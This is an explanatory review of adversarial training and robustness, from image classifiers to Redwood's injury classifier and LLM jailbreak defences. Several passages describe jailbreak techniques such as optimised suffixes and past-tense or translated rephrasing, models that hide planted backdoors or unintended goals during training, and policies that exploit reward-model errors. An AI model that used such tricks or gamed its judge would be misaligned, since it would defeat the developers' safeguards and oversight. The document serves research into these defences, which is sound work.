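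Most of the authors conclude from this that a defence which raises test error should count as making a system less secure. They reason that, unless one knows a lot about the attacker, a classifier that errs on more of the input space can only be easier to attack.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagrees in a separate passage of the same paper, arguing that the total volume of errors matters little to an attacker. It matters more whether errors are easy to find, work repeatedly and carry over to other models. The one-step gradient-sign attack produces a single altered version of each image. Together these versions take up no volume in the space of images, yet most undefended networks misclassify them. An attacker can reliably exploit such errors, which a test set of ordinary images will never reveal.

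Which side is right depends on whether the attacker needs a particular input to succeed. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is by far the easier target for someone who must get one specific photograph through with small changes, because PGD fools it on nearly every photograph. A troll who wants to post any offensive picture, and has thousands to choose from, doesn't need gradients. The troll can try unaltered pictures until one gets through, which is easier against the robust network because it misclassifies more of them.

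Goodfellow adds that it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. A designer should estimate how often attacks will happen and choose the model accordingly.

### The break-even rate of attack

Suppose that a share p of inputs come from an attacker who follows the threat model exactly, and that the rest are ordinary. Let C₀ and R₀ be the clean and robust accuracy of the ordinary network, and C₁ and R₁ those of the adversarially trained one. Their overall accuracies are

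ordinary: (1 − p)C₀ + pR₀

adversarially trained: (1 − p)C₁ + pR₁

The adversarially trained network is better if its gain on attacked inputs, p(R₁ − R₀), exceeds its loss on ordinary ones, (1 − p)(C₀ − C₁). The two are equal when

p = (C₀ − C₁) / ((C₀ − C₁) + (R₁ − R₀))

In words, the break-even rate is the clean accuracy lost, divided by the sum of the clean accuracy lost and the robust accuracy gained.

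Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 points and raised its robust accuracy by 42.3 points, from 3.5% to 45.8%. It therefore raises overall accuracy if attackers supply more than 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or 15.7%, of the images, which is about one in six.

Both robust accuracies are probably a little too high. When Mądry and colleagues attacked the ordinary network using a separately trained copy, its accuracy was 0.0%, lower than the 3.5% they measured with full access to the network. An attacker with full access could also have used the copy, so should do at least as well. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the stronger attack got stuck. For the adversarially trained network, Croce and Hein measured 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. With these figures, and 0% for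 the ordinary network under attack, the break-even rate is 15.5%, almost the same as before.

The defence does better against an attacker who has no access to the network. Against alterations computed on a copy, the adversarially trained network kept at least 64.2% accuracy, compared with 0.0% for the ordinary one. At those figures, the two networks are equally accurate overall when 11% of inputs are attacked.

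The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much damage as any other mistake, the break-even rate falls from 15.7% to 1.8%. The formula also assumes that every attacker makes small changes. If all mistakes are equally harmful but only one attack in ten uses small changes, and the other nine defeat both networks, as knocking down the stop sign would, then attacks of all kinds would have to make up 65% of inputs before adversarial training was worthwhile.

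Attackers also respond to the choice of model. A network that fails under almost every attack may attract more of them, so the attack rate before deployment can be a poor estimate of the rate afterwards. Anyone using the formula should try several rates, costs and kinds of attack rather than rely on one threshold.

### The 7.1% figure for adversarial logit pairing

Goodfellow's example of this kind of reasoning came from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Logits are the scores that a network gives to each class before converting them to probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to give an image and its altered version the same label. Logit pairing also penalises differences between their logits:

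training loss + λ × (average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²)

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the logit vectors for the original and altered images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to teach the network that the altered image resembles this particular cat, not just some cat.

On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack with their method, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training and 3.9% for training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Clean accuracy fell slightly, to 72%. In their plot, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the method breaks even with ordinary training when 7.1% of inputs are attacked. If the plot uses the same robust accuracies, the loss on clean images is about 2.1 points, since the gain under attack is 27.2 points and 2.1/(2.1 + 27.2) is about 0.07. Training on the mixture was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

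The 7.1% figure depends on attacks being limited to ten steps. In the same month that Gilmer and colleagues published the plot, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps on the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). The network's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacks produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Logit pairing had made the loss bumpier in places around each image, so gradient ascent needed more steps to find the adversarial examples, but it had not removed them.

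With a robust accuracy of 0.6%, the gain over ordinary training disappears, so no rate of attack justifies losing clean accuracy. In reply to Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan and colleagues said their published results came from other networks, which they had not released. How those networks would have done is unknown, but the released one does not support a threshold of 7.1%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a second released network, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller data set. Its accuracy was 31.8% under the standard ten-step attack and 3.6% under an attack with 400 steps and 100 random starting points. They also trained networks of their own, and some of these kept part of the gain even under the strongest attack. The table gives break-even rates calculated from their figures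 and those of Mądry and colleagues. Values of ε are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Data set and training | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8, PGD, wide network | 7.9 points | 42.3 points | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8, PGD, narrow network | 13.3 points | 42.9 points | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16, logit pairing | 11.5 points | 10.7 points | 51.8% |
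| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 16, PGD | 11.8 points | 15.9 points | 42.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 16, PGD and logit pairing | 16.0 points | 16.1 points | 49.8% |

On Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to adversarial training increased accuracy under attack by 0.2 points but reduced it on clean images by 4.2 points, which raised the break-even rate. On CIFAR-10 it did better than adversarial training under the strongest attack, but Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the network was really more robust or just harder to attack with gradients.

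Many published defences had similar problems. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Since most ordinary networks are near 0% under attack, overestimating the defended network's accuracy under attack makes the break-even rate look too low. A company that relied on the 7.1% could easily have chosen a model that was worse at every rate of attack.

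### Reasons that need no attacker

Gilmer and colleagues criticise only work that claims to improve security. They exempt general research on worst-case objectives, and defences against small changes when the goal is to improve generalisation or imitate biological vision. They suggest that researchers could present such defences as contributions to machine learning and drop the security claims. The lack of a real attacker who alters stop signs is therefore no objection to training on adversarial examples to count birds or recognise digits from another source.

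Their advice on measuring security also brings defence and generalisation closer together. Because nobody can write a formula for every change that preserves an image's content, they propose choosing several families of such changes, training on some and testing on the rest. Domain generalisation uses the same procedure when it holds out a domain, and a defence that succeeded on this test would be useful whether or not anyone was attacking.

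Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow and Mądry, give two reasons to study robustness to attacks besides stopping an attacker. One is to find failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. If a capable attacker tries hard to make the system fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that chance events won't make it fail either.

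This evidence is much stronger when the attacker fails than when the attacker succeeds. According to the formula of Ford and colleagues, random noise may almost never reach an error that a gradient-based attack finds easily, so a successful attack doesn't show that the system will fail in ordinary use. A failed attack is evidence only about the changes the attacker could make, so a network that resists small pixel changes may still fail in fog. The discussion of the injury classifier considers whether rare but very harmful failures can justify adversarial training.

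The other reason is to measure how far machine learning is from human abilities. Image classifiers can match people on ordinary photographs, but small changes that people ignore can reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing. This suggests that networks and people classify images very differently. The comparison is imperfect, because people also misclassify some adversarial examples when they have little time to look.

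There is a good case for testing networks with attacks, but a weaker one for training on them. Once researchers optimise robustness to small changes directly, a higher score may show only that the network has learned to handle those changes. Gilmer and colleagues report something like this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but the best solutions optimised the toy problem directly and didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

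Carlini and colleagues require a threat model even from researchers who have no attacker in mind. Without one, a claim that a network is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because some change will always fool the network. The same rule makes sense for distribution shift, because the claim that adversarial training improves generalisation is too vague to test until researchers state which changes the model should handle and how large they may be. Tests on held-out domains or corruptions partly meet this requirement, provided researchers choose them before tuning the method.

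### Guarantees for small changes

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend the study of small, norm-bounded alterations, and especially of certificates. A certificate is a proof that no alteration of size up to ε can change the network's prediction for a given input. For example, suppose a network's highest score exceeds its second highest by 3, and no alteration can shrink that gap by more than 10 per unit of distance. An alteration would then need a size of at least 3/10, or 0.3, to change the prediction. Once the bound of 10 has been computed, each new input can be checked almost instantly.

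A network's verified robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certificate. Mangal and colleagues prove that no norm-bounded attack can push accuracy below this share, if images with different labels are at least 2ε apart and small changes never alter the correct label. Accuracy under a particular attack gives no such guarantee. A certificate rules out unexpected drops like that of logit pairing, whose accuracy fell from 27.9% to 0.6%.

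Certificates still cover only small changes. One standard limit for showing progress is an l2 size of 36/255. An attacker could reach this limit by changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels out of 255. Stickers on a stop sign or a line across a digit are far larger changes.

A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction is stable. If the network confidently mistakes an unaltered photograph of a cat for a dog, that mistake can be certified, so the test-set attack still works. If a system rejects every input it cannot certify, an attacker can make it useless by causing rejections.

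Mangal and colleagues see resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security. Carlini and colleagues say that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. This holds if a realistic attacker can also make all the small changes, as the advertiser can. But an attacker who paints a stop sign cannot set every pixel in a car's camera. Mangal and colleagues recognise this problem and describe the norm-bounded attacker as too weak in some ways and too strong in others.

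They also argue that robustness is necessary for a model to use sound concepts. Their example is a network that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. A network that responds to meaningless pixel changes is likewise using something no person would accept as a reason. But a network that resists such changes can still rely on the tennis ball. In the Waterbirds example with two features, the robust classifier used only the background and failed on every bird in an unusual place.

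Training for robustness may also help make whole systems safer. In work on vision-based control, networks trained this way tended to be more accurate on images where small changes did not affect their prediction, and more accurate vision allowed stronger proofs of safety. A local robustness check could therefore help a system decide when to rely on its vision network. However, adversarial training does not necessarily raise overall accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it usually lowers it.

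Mangal and colleagues reply that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, because whenever the classes are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify. They object that in Tsipras and colleagues' task, inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. The existence of such a function is a good reason for research, but they accept that the function may be hard to learn. Anyone choosing between two trained networks today still has to compare the accuracy lost with the robustness gained.

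The most practical argument from Mangal and colleagues is that the mathematics of norm balls can be adapted to other changes. To guard against rotations, for example, a defender can limit the angle instead of the pixel changes, then search for errors or certify the model over the allowed angles. This requires knowing which changes to expect, and no formula covers everything a person would regard as the same picture. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues therefore prefer an exact guarantee for a narrow set of changes, while Gilmer and colleagues prefer rougher evidence about changes that attackers really make. For security, the rougher evidence seems more useful, since an attacker can use changes outside the narrow set.

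Mangal and colleagues concede that the practical impact of this research is unclear. Companies deploy models that are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and few use certified defences.

### Attackers of language models

By 2023 there was a much better example of an attacker than someone altering a stop sign. Companies had trained chatbots such as ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, and some users had an obvious motive to get around the refusals. Mangal and colleagues describe attacks in which a program searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. The search resembles the inner maximisation of adversarial training, and the attacker can adapt it to the model, so here a worst-case objective describes a real threat.

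However, the strings are gibberish, and the attacker does not need to hide them because nobody else has to read the message. The attacker's only constraint is to keep the request for harmful content in the message. In the taxonomy of Gilmer and colleagues, this attacker belongs in the same category as spammers and malware writers. A defence can keep the min-max form of adversarial training, but its perturbation set has to cover the messages that people can send, most of which lie far outside any small norm ball around an ordinary request.

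## The injury classifier: adversarial training without an outside attacker

If a system runs often enough, even its rarest mistakes will happen, whether or not anyone is attacking it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to train such mistakes out of a small classifier meant to block any story continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Redwood paid people to write injuries that the classifier missed, then trained it on their examples. The perturbation set had no norm or ε, because the writers could write anything.

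### A failure rate of one in a million

A system that fails catastrophically on one input in a million is 99.9999% accurate. Removing the failures would raise that by only 0.0001 percentage points, so average accuracy is a poor target. The failures are also unlikely to appear in the training data. With 166,210 examples, the number Ziegler and colleagues used, the chance of including even one is about 15%.

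In n independent trials, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Inputs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 7,000,000 | 99.9% |

A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the problem therefore needs about three million inputs, and someone has to check every output. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 examples at about $10,000, so labelling three million would cost about $1 million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that answers a million queries a day. That service would fail once a day on average, and almost certainly within its first week.

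An average can still be the right target if it weights mistakes by the harm they do. If one catastrophe is as bad as ten million ordinary mistakes, one catastrophe per million inputs adds as much expected harm as ten ordinary mistakes on every input. But nobody can estimate that average from a sample with no catastrophes in it. The argument for searching is therefore mainly about how to find failures, so someone who cares only about expected harm can accept it too.

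Searching for failures can be much faster than random sampling. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated humanoids trained to stand without falling. A typical one fell about once in 110,000 runs. The researchers trained a second network to predict which starting positions lead to falls, using data from earlier in training, when falls were more common. When they started from the positions this network rated most dangerous, they found a fall after a median of 33 runs. This method works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures.

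### The task and the threshold

Redwood's system gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction, and the model generated a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, or to reveal that an existing one was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, including illness and death. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried again, up to 100 times.

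Ziegler and colleagues used injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophes because ordinary people can recognise an injury. They assumed that people can spot a catastrophe if they look closely at an output, but can check only tens of thousands of outputs in training, while a system might produce hundreds of millions in use.

A low threshold blocks more injuries, but it also blocks more harmless sentences. To find out how low they could set it, the researchers asked contractors to pick the better continuation from each pair. From these choices they estimated how often people would prefer the filtered output to the unfiltered output, with 50% meaning no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%. The system therefore blocked any sentence that scored above about 0.002.

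At that threshold the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet the preference rate was still between 49.2% and 49.6%. There are many good ways to continue a story, so rejecting some of them does little harm to quality. Discarding a quarter of the correct answers would do more harm in a system that must give one correct answer, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to other tasks.

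### Three rounds of search

After training a baseline classifier, they collected adversarial examples in three ways:

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a story if they thought it contained an injury and the score was below 0.05. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the handwritten examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This gave 12,514 more.
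3. Contractors rewrote injurious stories with a tool. It highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This gave 4,904.

In the third round, a person carried out the inner maximisation with the help of a gradient, using it to find where to change the text and checking that somebody still got hurt. In one session, the starting text had a character who expected to search "over a hundred bodies" in a building, and it scored 0.67. After 23 minutes of substitutions and additions, it scored 0.002.

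Human labellers checked all the examples, because many turned out to contain no injury. When Ziegler and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training set, they removed the same number of ordinary ones, so a larger data set cannot explain the results. Every classifier, including the baseline, also trained on small automatic perturbations of its inputs, so the comparison measures what the searches added beyond those perturbations.

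### Results

The table compares the baseline with the classifier trained on all three kinds of adversarial example.

| Measure | Baseline | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test snippets blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
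| Estimated failure rate of the filtered output | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |

The contractors took roughly twice as long, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the training probably did not introduce most of the remaining failures.

In-distribution performance held but did not clearly improve. Each of the two estimated failure rates rests on only two missed injuries, far too few to tell the rates apart. The lower rate is still 22 failures per million outputs. Nearly all of the reliability came from the strict threshold. About 2.4% of test snippets contained an injury, and the baseline had already cut that rate by a factor of about 800 before any of the searches.

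At a failure rate of 0.003%, finding a failure by random sampling would cost about $10,000. A contractor could find one for about $8 with the tool, or about $12 without it at the same pay rate, so most of the saving came from searching deliberately rather than from the tool.

However, the failures the contractors found differ from those that occur in use, because the contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves, including sentences that the language model would almost never produce. The time it takes to find a failure is therefore weak evidence about how often the system will fail in use. In this experiment, that time doubled without any measurable change in the failure rate.

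### Redwood's later account

Redwood had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. The team later wrote that it had fallen well short of this and that its first announcement had been too positive. Random sampling still turned up failures. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury.

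The team blamed several of its own choices. It had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had died earlier. The classifier therefore had few blatant injuries to learn from. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on a one-step attack had failed similarly, resisting that attack but not a better one.

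The model may also have been too small. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 0.002, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held out for validation, although most of them contained injuries.

Redwood concluded that the project was not a clean negative result, because better choices might have worked. That seems right, but it also means the project gives little support to the hope that searching for failures can make catastrophic ones vanishingly rare.

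### Barnes's four reasons

Whether a better search would help depends on why the model fails. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher whom Ziegler and colleagues thank for discussions, distinguishes four situations in *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*:

- The model has learned a bad shortcut that happens to work on the training data. Adversarial examples separate the shortcut from the intended rule, and they need not be serious failures to do so.
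- The model has a goal its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training only because this serves that goal. A search might trick it into revealing this.
- The model normally does what its developers want, but an attacker or a very unlikely input can trigger harmful behaviour. The search should look for the most damaging cases.
- The model has the right goal but makes mistakes, such as failing to notice an oncoming car. Here too the most damaging cases matter most.

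The first reason is the familiar argument about generalisation, which applies only if the search breaks the right correlation. For Waterbirds, the search must change backgrounds, which small pixel changes do not do.

Redwood's failures were mostly simple mistakes. The team said that a small classifier could miss an injury just because it misunderstood the sentence, and that a larger model would do better. It wanted future experiments to use failures that require skill, because a model able to cause a catastrophe of that kind should also be able to learn to avoid it. The project is therefore weak evidence about models with unintended goals.

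According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden bad behaviour in language models and found that adversarial training taught the models to conceal it better instead of removing it.

### A learned judge under pressure

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives another reason to care about rare failures. Developers often train one model using scores from another. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, gradient descent pushes the language model towards them, so it can act as an adversary even when there is no outside attacker.

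Suppose a judge wrongly gives its highest score to one answer in a million. A system that submits one random answer will almost never benefit from the mistake. But if it generates a million answers and submits the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it submits an overrated one. Training on the score has a similar effect without listing all the answers, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

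A worst-case objective suits this kind of distribution shift much better than the shift caused by a new scanner, because a model trained on a judge's scores moves towards that judge's errors. FAR.AI considers the pressure on the judge high when its score is the training signal and lower when developers use it only to evaluate a finished model. Redwood's filter was under light pressure because the system only resampled sentences until one passed.

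Better average performance may not remove the problem. FAR.AI trained a program to exploit KataGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go. The program beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, although training it took less than 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

Two later papers applied adversarial training to the reward model itself. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to write poor answers that a reward model overrates, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. They report that this reduced exploitation of the reward model and made RLHF more stable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that language models trained with adversarially trained reward models tended to drift less from their starting point and did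 better than those trained with the ordinary reward model. Stronger adversarial training of the reward model did not significantly improve results further.

These results support FAR.AI's description of the problem, and the search in training closely resembles the pressure the judge will face. But the results concern errors that optimisation makes common, so they do not show that adversarial training can remove a failure that still occurs one time in a million. FAR.AI was more interested in alignment methods that still work when the judge is vulnerable. It gave only a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society.

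### Ray's criticism and the limits of search

Many papers on ε-ball attacks claimed to help with AI safety, alignment or generalisation, and the machine learning researcher Alex Ray considers nearly all of those claims wrong. This criticism does not apply to Redwood's project, because its searchers could write any text. Ray also objects to adversarial training more broadly, arguing that it mainly makes models more capable by removing errors developers can already see, and leaves the errors they cannot see. Ray suspects that it also adds new adversarial examples of a different kind while removing old ones.

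Redwood's results are some evidence against that last suspicion, since attacks on the final classifier also worked on earlier ones. The results fit the point about visible errors better. The contractors found borderline injuries and the classifier improved on those, but it still missed blatant ones that the contractors had not thought of.

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million, and a search can generate inputs that account for 90% of the failure probability. If training removes all of those failures and adds no others, the rate falls to one in ten million. A service with a million queries a day then fails about every ten days instead of every day. But the search now finds nothing, just as it would if it had covered every failure. To check whether any failures remain, the developers need a different search or about thirty million random tests, which would give them a 95% chance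 of seeing at least one.

Some failures may be triggered only by inputs that no practical search can find. Redwood imagined a model that misbehaves only when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. An adversary might know about this weakness and still be unable to produce such a blockchain. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random, which gives about 1 in 10^77. One proposed remedy, discussed in the section on language models, is to perturb a model's internal activations instead of its inputs.

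### Measuring rare failures

A search can also help to estimate how often failures happen, if one knows how much more likely it makes them. This is importance sampling. If inputs x have probability p(x) in use and probability q(x) in the search, then

failure rate = average over the search of (p(x)/q(x)) × (1 if the system fails on x, 0 otherwise)

Suppose all the failures come from one input, which has a probability of one in a million in use, and the search draws it one time in ten. Each failure found then counts as 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. A tenth of the draws are failures, so the average over all draws is 0.000001, the correct rate. Redwood's contractors were not drawing from a known distribution, so their successes could not be converted into a failure rate this way. If the search almost never draws some kinds of failure, the estimate will usually leave them out.

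Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower such an estimate amounts to adversarial training, because it means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. They also tried fitting a probability distribution to a model's internal values and extrapolating to the rare cases, which requires no example of a failure. This method beat random sampling on small language models but did worse than importance sampling. Developers might still one day use it to reduce failures that no search can find.

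By 2026, researchers could measure much rarer events. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request. They also drew answers from a deliberately less safe version of each model and reweighted those answers. This gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

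In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by changing a model's weights to make a chosen event more common. For the rarest events in their simplest test, this was over 800 times as efficient as random sampling. The estimates are still rough. On GPT-2, a small older model, estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically off by no more than a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs.

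Both methods estimate how often random variation in a model's answers leads to failure on a given input, but neither trains the model to stop failing. Developers could use them to check whether adversarial training had reduced the failure rate on inputs they already have, which Redwood could not do with two missed injuries. Finding inputs that cause failures is still difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that red-teaming, or trying to make a system fail before release, regularly misses failures that appear after deployment.

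## Language models: worst-case training and coverage of ordinary requests

A language model that resists elaborate attacks may still answer a harmful request when somebody puts it in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to poor generalisation. Real attackers make these requests, but the requests are ordinary sentences that nobody optimised against a particular model. They work because the training data contained too few requests like them.

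### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Adversarial training on images relies on being able to change a pixel slightly. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can only be replaced with a different one. An attacker who adds 20 tokens to a request, from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about 10^90 combinations to choose from. A program can use gradients to find promising replacements, but it still has to try many of them.

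The goal is also different, in that a chatbot should avoid giving harmful answers however people word their requests, so an alteration to a request doesn't have to preserve its meaning. The search is usually for an alteration that produces one particular harmful answer.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduces continuous adversarial training (CAT), which avoids the search over words. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and CAT adds a small vector δᵢ to each embedding. Embeddings can vary smoothly, so projected gradient descent works on them much as it does on pixels.

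Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer y and a refusal s. The inner search looks for the perturbation δ, with every δᵢ no longer than ε, that makes y most likely. The model then minimises

log p(y | x + δ) − log p(s | x + δ)

where x + δ stands for the perturbed embeddings. If the harmful answer has a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.1, this loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.6, it falls to −4.1. A model could also achieve a low loss by refusing everything, so CAT adds the usual training loss on ordinary conversations.

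R2D2, an earlier method that searched over real tokens, needed 2,570 passes through the model to make one adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes as CAT over the whole of training.

They set ε at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so the perturbation set around a word probably contains no other word. Any protection against real text therefore has to come from generalisation.

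There is good evidence that some protection carries over. When another language model repeatedly rewrote harmful requests, it succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against a similar one trained with CAT. Fine-tuning with a variant of the method but without the perturbations did not improve robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between losses under embedding and token attacks, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

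Fu and Wang (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. For simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs. The bound falls as the embedding radius ε used in training grows, and it also depends on how strongly the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang therefore penalise uneven stretching, and report a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six language models. However, the inputs in their theory are continuous numbers, so the proof does not cover replacing one word with another.

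### Searching around a request and covering the others

Xhonneux and colleagues had already noticed a failure that a better search would not fix. The model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused harmful requests phrased as commands but answered them when they were phrased as polite questions. Nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse based on grammar, a spurious feature like the water background in photos of ducks.

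Hu and colleagues describe the general problem by comparing two averages:

population robust risk = average, over all natural requests that lead to harmful answers, of the worst loss near each request

empirical robust risk = the same average over the requests in the training set

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss on the training requests in the hope of lowering the loss on other requests. It can fail because the inner search misses the worst perturbation (an optimisation error) or because the training requests represent the others badly (an approximation error). Most research has focused on the inner search.

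Suppose 60% of harmful requests are commands, 20% are polite questions and 20% are in the past tense. A model trained only on commands fails on 1% of the commands, 40% of the polite questions and 50% of the past-tense requests, so its overall failure rate is 18.6%. Training with a perfect search around the commands would eliminate the failures on commands, but would reduce the overall rate only to 18%. Training on some examples of the other two kinds would reduce it to 2.6% if it cut the failure rate on each to 5%.

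An attacker who knows about the weakness will always use the past tense and succeed half the time. Covering the distribution of ordinary requests therefore matters for security as well as generalisation, but the average failure rate over those requests understates the risk from anyone who can choose the wording.

A larger ε is not a good substitute for coverage. Putting a request into the past tense changes several tokens and may change its length, so the new version is far from the original in embedding space, even though a person would recognise both as the same request. The Wasserstein version of adversarial training uses this embedding distance to measure how far a training sample is from its source.

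### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues fill the gap with requests from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and learns which answers follow a request. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also start from an answer and propose requests that might have led to it. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), has five steps:

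1. Take a harmful answer y from an existing data set.
2. Have the diffusion model write 1,000 requests x that could precede it.
3. Try each request on the model that needs protection, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers according to an automatic judge.
4. Perturb the embeddings of these requests with CAT's inner search.
5. Update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, while keeping its answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

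Without the term that protects ordinary answers, the objectives are:

CAT: average over pairs (x, y) in the training set of max L(x + δ, y)

DAT: average over y in the training set, and over x drawn from p(x | y), of max L(x + δ, y)

Here L is CAT's loss and p(x | y) is the diffusion model's distribution of requests for a given answer. The new average addresses the approximation error, and the maximum over δ still addresses the optimisation error. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues set no effective limit on the size of δ. The number of search steps limits the attack instead, so the maximum is no longer taken over a clearly defined perturbation set.

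They also prove that

|population robust risk − DAT risk| ≤ 2Mt

where M is the largest possible size of the loss, and t measures how far the diffusion model's requests differ from natural ones. Specifically, t is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of requests, averaged over harmful answers. With M = 4 and t = 0.05, the risks differ by at most 0.4. If the distributions do not overlap at all, t is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

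The theorem assumes that t is small, which is hard to check for text. It also describes training on everything the diffusion model writes, but step 3 keeps only the 16 of every 1,000 requests that work best against the model, so the training set is a deliberately biased sample. In practice, the method combines coverage with a second worst-case search over whole sentences.

### Results on two language models

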